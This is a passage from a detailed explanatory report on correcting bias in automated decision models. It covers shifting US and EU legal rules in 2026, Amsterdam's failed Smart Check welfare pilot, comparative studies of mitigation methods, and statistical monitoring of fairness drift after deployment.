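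In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel argued in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that existing federal guidelines are unconstitutional. It read Title VII as requiring an employer to show only that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". Most screening models would probably meet that standard. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already stopped disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned to rescind interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the 80% benchmark, effective January 2027.

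The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, followed on 7 August, voting 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims. It also modified compliance obligations from three past cases. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that a separate FTC proposal, which treats "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deceptive, could also reach models that correct for bias. This is an opponent's reading of a proposal, but it might make a vendor hesitate to correct for bias.

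The FTC mainly argues that almost any practice affects groups differently, so companies that fear lawsuits start balancing outcomes by race. The lending table supports the first claim. The lender in the table could defend itself by showing its losses on Mid loans, but the FTC says such defences often give little protection in practice.

The strongest reply is that treatment claims don't cover harm that nobody intended. For example, choosing cost as the care-management algorithm's target looks like an honest mistake. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would give the manufacturer little legal reason to look for such a mistake.

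### What private suits and state laws still require

Federal agencies have changed what they will enforce, but they can't repeal a statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the June opinion neither changes Title VII nor ends private disparate-impact suits. The legal position differs from law to law.

| Law | What it covers | Disparate impact now |
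|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Applicants can still sue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | The new rule excludes it, but courts may read the Act differently |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-secured loans | Borrowers can still sue, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| State laws | Varies | Often covered, for example in New York and Massachusetts |

The bank could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over its mortgages, but federal law probably doesn't allow one over its credit cards. A model used for both would have to meet the stricter standard. For this reason, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

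Regulation B could also change again. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the consumer finance bureau in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They want the court to stop the changes on disparate impact, special purpose programmes and the ban on discouraging applicants. The National Fair Housing Alliance had already filed a suit in Washington, according to NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case. US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the bureau will have to persuade them that the Act itself excludes disparate impact.

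Some states and cities have added rules for automated hiring. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. The city's law doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply. Pressure to correct it would have to come from the publicity or from a lawsuit based on the figures.

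Checking for a gap may get harder. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Those reports cover only people already employed, so an employer that wants to know whom a screening tool rejected has to keep its own records of applicants.

### Using group data only in training

Constrained training seems to avoid this conflict, because the model can use people's group membership during training but not when making decisions. Legal scholars disagree about whether this still counts as disparate treatment.

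In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent treats a race-aware constraint as a form of affirmative action and argues that it can be lawful. His argument relies on Supreme Court decisions that allow employers to take some voluntary affirmative action. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans on 30 June 2026, but this doesn't reverse the decisions, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out.

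*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that many such repairs are not affirmative action and need no special justification. An employer that rebuilds its model because it works badly for Black applicants has taken race into account, but it hasn't necessarily preferred anyone because of race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* gives this view some support. The Supreme Court said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it, but it faulted New Haven for discarding results that candidates had already earned. Retraining a model for future applicants looks more like designing a test, provided that the employer doesn't use the new model to undo past decisions.

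The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer that added a constraint to raise one group's selection rate would be discriminating intentionally even if the finished model had no access to race. Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally good models could also be suspect, which is hard to reconcile with the third step of a Title VII claim. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts.

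In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, the computer scientists Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) raise a different objection. They built an artificial hiring dataset in which hair length was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. A model trained to equalise outcomes without seeing sex at decision time rewarded long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, some of the people it was meant to help. Lipton and colleagues argue that separate thresholds for men and women reduce a gap more accurately and more openly. If they are right, a law that forbids separate thresholds but permits this kind of training steers organisations towards the worse correction.

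A correction is easier to defend when the organisation has a reason for it that doesn't depend on group membership. Replacing cost with illness as the prediction target in a care-management model makes the model better at finding sick people, whatever their race. The same applies to fixing false records or miscalibrated scores for everyone. A constraint whose only purpose is to equalise selection rates has no such reason and carries more legal risk.

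### The European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the provider, which develops a system, and to the deployer, which uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, while an employer that rents a tool is normally only a deployer. The employer can become the provider if it substantially modifies the tool, which may discourage it from making technical corrections itself.

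Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. To do this they may need data that EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnicity, health or religion. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets them process such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

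- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who can see it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or accesses it.
- The provider deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not in the sensitive category, so an organisation can examine those gaps under ordinary privacy rules. The ban on sharing makes ethnicity gaps harder to examine in a rented tool, because the employer may hold applicants' ethnicity while the vendor holds the model. The 2024 wording also gives the permission only to providers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. An employer should check whether the amended Act covers it, and from what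 date.

Permission to process the data does not include permission to base decisions on group membership. EU equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination and allows only limited positive action. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for posts where women were under-represented. A lower threshold for one sex would probably face a similar challenge.

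The Act also requires corrections directly, while US federal law does so only through the threat of lawsuits. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell the deployers. A deployer that has reason to think a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This applies even to an employer that can't retrain its vendor's model.

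These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but in 2026 EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on equality and privacy law.

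## Do corrections hold up after deployment?

A correction that closes a gap in past records may not close it among new applicants. Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare model is unusually well documented because the city disclosed the model's code and ran journalists' tests on its own records.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag harms applicants even if they eventually get the money. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to flag fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

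The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The features did not include sex, nationality or age. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations that staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

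The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first model treated people with and without Dutch nationality quite differently.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
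| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, as too focused on the model's efficiency. Dutch applicants look worse off by the rejected measure. The city's measure is practical because staff can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags.

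But it also depends on the share of each group with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought wrong flags down to 13.7% of applicants in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

By the city's measure, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Staff reweighted the training data by nationality and outcome to correct this. In tests, the gap nearly disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

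The city piloted the corrected model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. Investigations increased, and according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying which applications to investigate. In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

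*Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment and better selection of cases among the model's advantages, although both claims date from before the pilot.

### What a higher threshold would have fixed

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases are worth investigating will give scores that are too high for a population in which few are. If the true share among applicants was 7%, and the training cases differed from ordinary ones only in their mix of outcomes, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that a case was worth investigating. To flag only applicants whose real chance was at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

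The reversal is harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags overall, but there is no particular reason to expect that it equalised them between groups. In tests, the same corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The reweighing therefore can't be the whole explanation either, and something differed between the tests and the pilot.

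The applicants may have changed. In the lending table, suppose the lender raises group B's true positive rate to 62.1%, the same as group A's, by approving 40% of group B's Mid applicants. The next year, group A has ten fewer people in the High band and ten more in the Mid band. The lender now approves 27 of the 54 people in group A who would repay, so group A's rate falls to 50% while group B's stays at 62.1%. The gap has reversed even though the scores are still accurate and nobody has changed the thresholds.

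The people judging the cases may also have changed their standards, or the reversal may be partly due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women in the pilot (invented numbers), the 2.2-point difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points, which is weak evidence of a real gap. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, chance would be a less likely explanation.

Comparing the model with caseworkers during the pilot might have helped. Lighthouse Reports says this was impossible because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The earlier tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did worse in the pilot. That could be a coincidence, or it could mean that staff's judgments of the cases were partly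 at fault.

The correction also affected people it wasn't aimed at. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighing by nationality widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighing could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

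These findings have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists relied on totals that the city calculated for them. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, or all of its published results.

### One adjustment in eight evaluations

A wider test published in September 2026 had more encouraging results than Amsterdam's case. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, by the independent researcher Nithin Narla, applied Fairlearn's group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, including reoffending, income, lending, health care and education. The aim was demographic parity, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates, and the thresholds usually worked where that gap was originally large.

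The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model that had an original gap above 20 percentage points. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school data, and counting those data once changes this result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept. The gap grew in 3 of the 4 combinations with an original gap below 5 points.

The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla changed how he measured the gap or chose the thresholds.

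| Data and model | Original result | Changed procedure | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 points | Ignore groups with under 30 test records | 38.5 → 18.7 points |
| Reoffending, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | Same | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | Same | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | Same | 30.2 → 7.8 |
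| School results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Choose thresholds on held-out data | 23.5 → 0.7 |

The reoffending test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could change the measured gap a lot. The school model failed for a different reason. A random forest can fit its training cases almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those cases are set for scores far more accurate than those it will give new people. Choosing the thresholds on held-out data, which the model hasn't learned from, avoids this problem. But with only 395 pupils in the dataset, reporting a gap of 0.7 points is much more precise than the evidence justifies.

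Ignoring small groups makes the measurement steadier, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. An organisation could instead combine several years of records for those groups, or examine each case by hand.

The evidence that corrections harm nearly fair models is limited. It comes from four combinations in two lending datasets. The gap grew in three of them, with the largest increase from 0.9 to 3.1 points and another of only 0.1 points. Measuring the gap before correcting it still makes sense, because a correction can easily create a new gap when there is little to fix.

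The study also shows that a single measure can mislead. In the Lending Club data, one model initially predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and did so 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was almost exactly 1 because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although the true rate was 20%. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have refused about ten times as many people after the correction as before. Part of this increase came from optimising the model for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on people who default and people who repay.

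### How much the result depends on the test

The same correction can look much fairer or less fair depending on how the data is divided into training and test records. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) found this by randomly dividing each of five datasets ten times. On the Adult census data, the method with perhaps the best balance between accuracy and equal selection of men and women also varied widely in fairness between divisions.

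*FairPrep* (2019) couldn't reproduce those results exactly but found similar variation. It also criticised the comparison for tuning the settings of the corrections but not of the ordinary models, which may have made the ordinary models look worse than they were. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for corrections made during training, adds that small differences in how researchers prepare the data can markedly change results.

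*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced some of this uncertainty by repeating every test 50 times. The study applied 17 corrections to seven kinds of model on eight tasks. The corrections significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over four fairness measures, but significantly lowered measures of predictive performance in 53%. They narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%.

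They also compared the corrections with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. This narrows many fairness gaps but lowers accuracy, so a useful correction ought to do better. Reweighing either beat this baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, more than any other method. It made both worse in 12% of runs, compared with 25% across all 17 methods.

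The choice of fairness measure mattered here too. When Chen and colleagues tuned reject-option classification to equalise selection rates, accuracy and the gap in selection rates both got worse in only 1.3% of runs, but accuracy and the gap in true and false positive rates both got worse in 22.6% of runs.

These results don't show that an organisation should choose reweighing. Saini and colleagues found no significant benefit from it overall, and Amsterdam's reweighed model passed its tests and then failed its pilot. The simpler models in Chen and colleagues' study also used default settings, which *FairPrep* warns against.

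Repeated random divisions can't reveal drift, because all the records come from the same period. A lender should also train on older applications and test on the most recent ones. The final check needs fresh cases. Amsterdam chose reweighing in response to the gap in its 2021–22 applications. If the city judged the corrected model on those same applications, some of the apparent success may have been specific to them.

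Biased test data can also hide a gap between groups. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and others in which resampling hiring data seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures. But they still found a gap of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, where researchers send employers matched applications.

### Detecting drift

A correction that passes a good test can still stop working later. Narla proposes watching for this with a cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small excesses over time so that a lasting problem triggers an alert even if no single month looks alarming. His version tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points plus 1 point of slack. In the standard form, the running total is

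new total = max(0, old total + this month's gap − 11),

and the monitor raises an alert when the total exceeds 10. Suppose a lender's gap is 9 points in January, then 12, 14, 15 and 16. The total goes from 0 to 1, 4, 8 and 13, so the alert comes in May. A rule that reacted only to a gap above 20 points would have missed the change.

Narla simulated the drift by moving each corrected model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size, so the test can't show how often or how quickly corrections fail in practice. Of 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. One of these gaps had shrunk from 29.0 points to 19.3, which an audit could have recorded as a success. The monitor flagged five more models seven or eight steps after the drift began and never flagged the remaining seven.

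In real use, the monthly gap also varies by chance. If the lender has 100 applicants from each group a month and a steady true gap of 9 points, the measured gap has a standard error of about 6 points. By a standard approximation, the monitor would then raise a false alarm roughly every 14 months. Doubling the alert level to 20 would lengthen that interval to about four and a half years, but it would also increase the average time to detect a rise to 16 points from about three months to five. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the same kind of monitor to gaps in clinical models, reports both the time between false alarms and the detection delay. It describes its monitoring as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

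An alert doesn't identify the cause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the mix of people, changes in how their features relate to the outcome, and a decline in the model's performance, including whether errors concentrate in particular groups. If more of a lender's applicants fall into the Mid band, the lender may only need new group thresholds. If Mid applicants start repaying 30% of the time instead of 50%, the lender has to recalibrate or retrain the model.

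*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a change in the data as harmful only if it raises the model's errors too far above their pre-deployment level. A lender would learn late whether this had happened, because defaults can take months or years to appear. It can monitor selection rates straight away but has to wait for repayment outcomes to monitor true positive rates.

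An organisation that rents a model can check whether the vendor has changed it by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of test cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a way to limit the number of queries by checking cases one at a time and stopping once there is enough evidence that the gap is within or beyond a chosen tolerance. Because the cases are fixed, they don't show whether the applicants have changed.

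Some researchers design corrections that are easier to update. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) uses a separate step that alters applicants' features before they reach the model. When the data drift, the organisation refits only that step. The method requires information about how small changes in the features affect the model's loss, which a vendor that returns only scores doesn't provide. It also requires recent outcomes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) instead aims to make a model robust in advance to a range of possible group sizes. Its tests on income and reoffending data changed the groups' shares artificially, so they don't establish how the model would perform under real drift.

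### Later effects on the people a correction helps

A monitor could show equal true positive rates across groups for years while the loans added to equalize those rates harmed the borrowers who received them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu and colleagues, 2018) models a credit score that rises when a borrower repays and falls by a larger amount when a borrower defaults. It shows that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

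Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In group B, each loan adds an average of 52.5 points in the High band, where 90% repay, and removes an average of 37.5 points in the Mid band, where half repay.

| Loans to group B | Average change in score across the group |
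|---|---|
| 20 High | +10.5 points |
| 20 High and 16 Mid (true positive rate equal to group A's) | +4.5 points |
| 20 High and all 40 Mid | −4.5 points |

Equalising the true positive rates therefore makes the group's average score rise less than it would without the correction, and approving the whole Mid band makes the average fall. The lender's threshold of 75% is stricter than the borrowers' break-even point of 67%, so lending to people between the two would lose the lender money but help the borrowers on average. The lending table has nobody in that range.

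This calculation leaves out several benefits of approving more people. A loan that pays for a car or a training course can help someone who later defaults, and a refusal can push people towards a more expensive lender. The extra loans also give the lender repayment records it would otherwise lack, which may improve its next model. Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round of lending, so it can't show how these effects add up. A lender that approves more people should track what happens to them, including their debts and later credit scores.

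Following people for longer doesn't guarantee that a correction will last. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of fairness in deployed systems, shows that a monitor can check a fixed number of decisions without assumptions about how the world changes, but can't check an unlimited future without them.

### Trials, staged release and a stopping rule

Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Galdón-Clavell notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use, and that a study of Germany's employment service examined models the service never deployed. An organisation that corrects a system will therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself.

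The safest start is a trial in which the corrected model scores live cases while staff decide them as before, unaffected by the scores. The organisation then compares the scores with the staff's decisions. Amsterdam did something similar when experts rechecked old applications. To estimate true positive rates, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the people the model didn't flag.

The trial has to be large enough to detect a difference in error rates. With the invented rates above, 10% of men and 12.2% of women wrongly flagged, the city would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That is four times as many applications as the pilot covered. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have been about long enough at the pilot's pace. But continuing the pilot would have exposed thousands more people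 to a model that already seemed biased, so a trial without consequences for applicants would have been a better way to collect the cases.

The next stage is to use the model for a small random share of cases and the existing process for the rest. If women do worse in both groups, the cause probably lies in the applicants or in how investigators judge them. If they do worse only under the model, the model is more likely the cause. Lighthouse Reports says Amsterdam's model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city couldn't make this comparison. The organisation can increase the share gradually if the results hold up.

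An organization that deploys a corrected model should decide beforehand what results would make it stop. De Koning said that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but no amount of data can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so a usable rule has to set a tolerance. For example, the city could have agreed to stop if the data showed with reasonable confidence that the model was over 20% more likely to wrongly flag one group than another, or if investigations rose above their previous level. The rule should also cover groups the correction wasn't designed for, such as parents.

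The city should also account for repeated checks. If nothing is wrong and it applies a 5% significance test to each month's new cases, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative-sum monitor or a sequential test lets the city set a more acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

The plan also has to cover what happens after stopping. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
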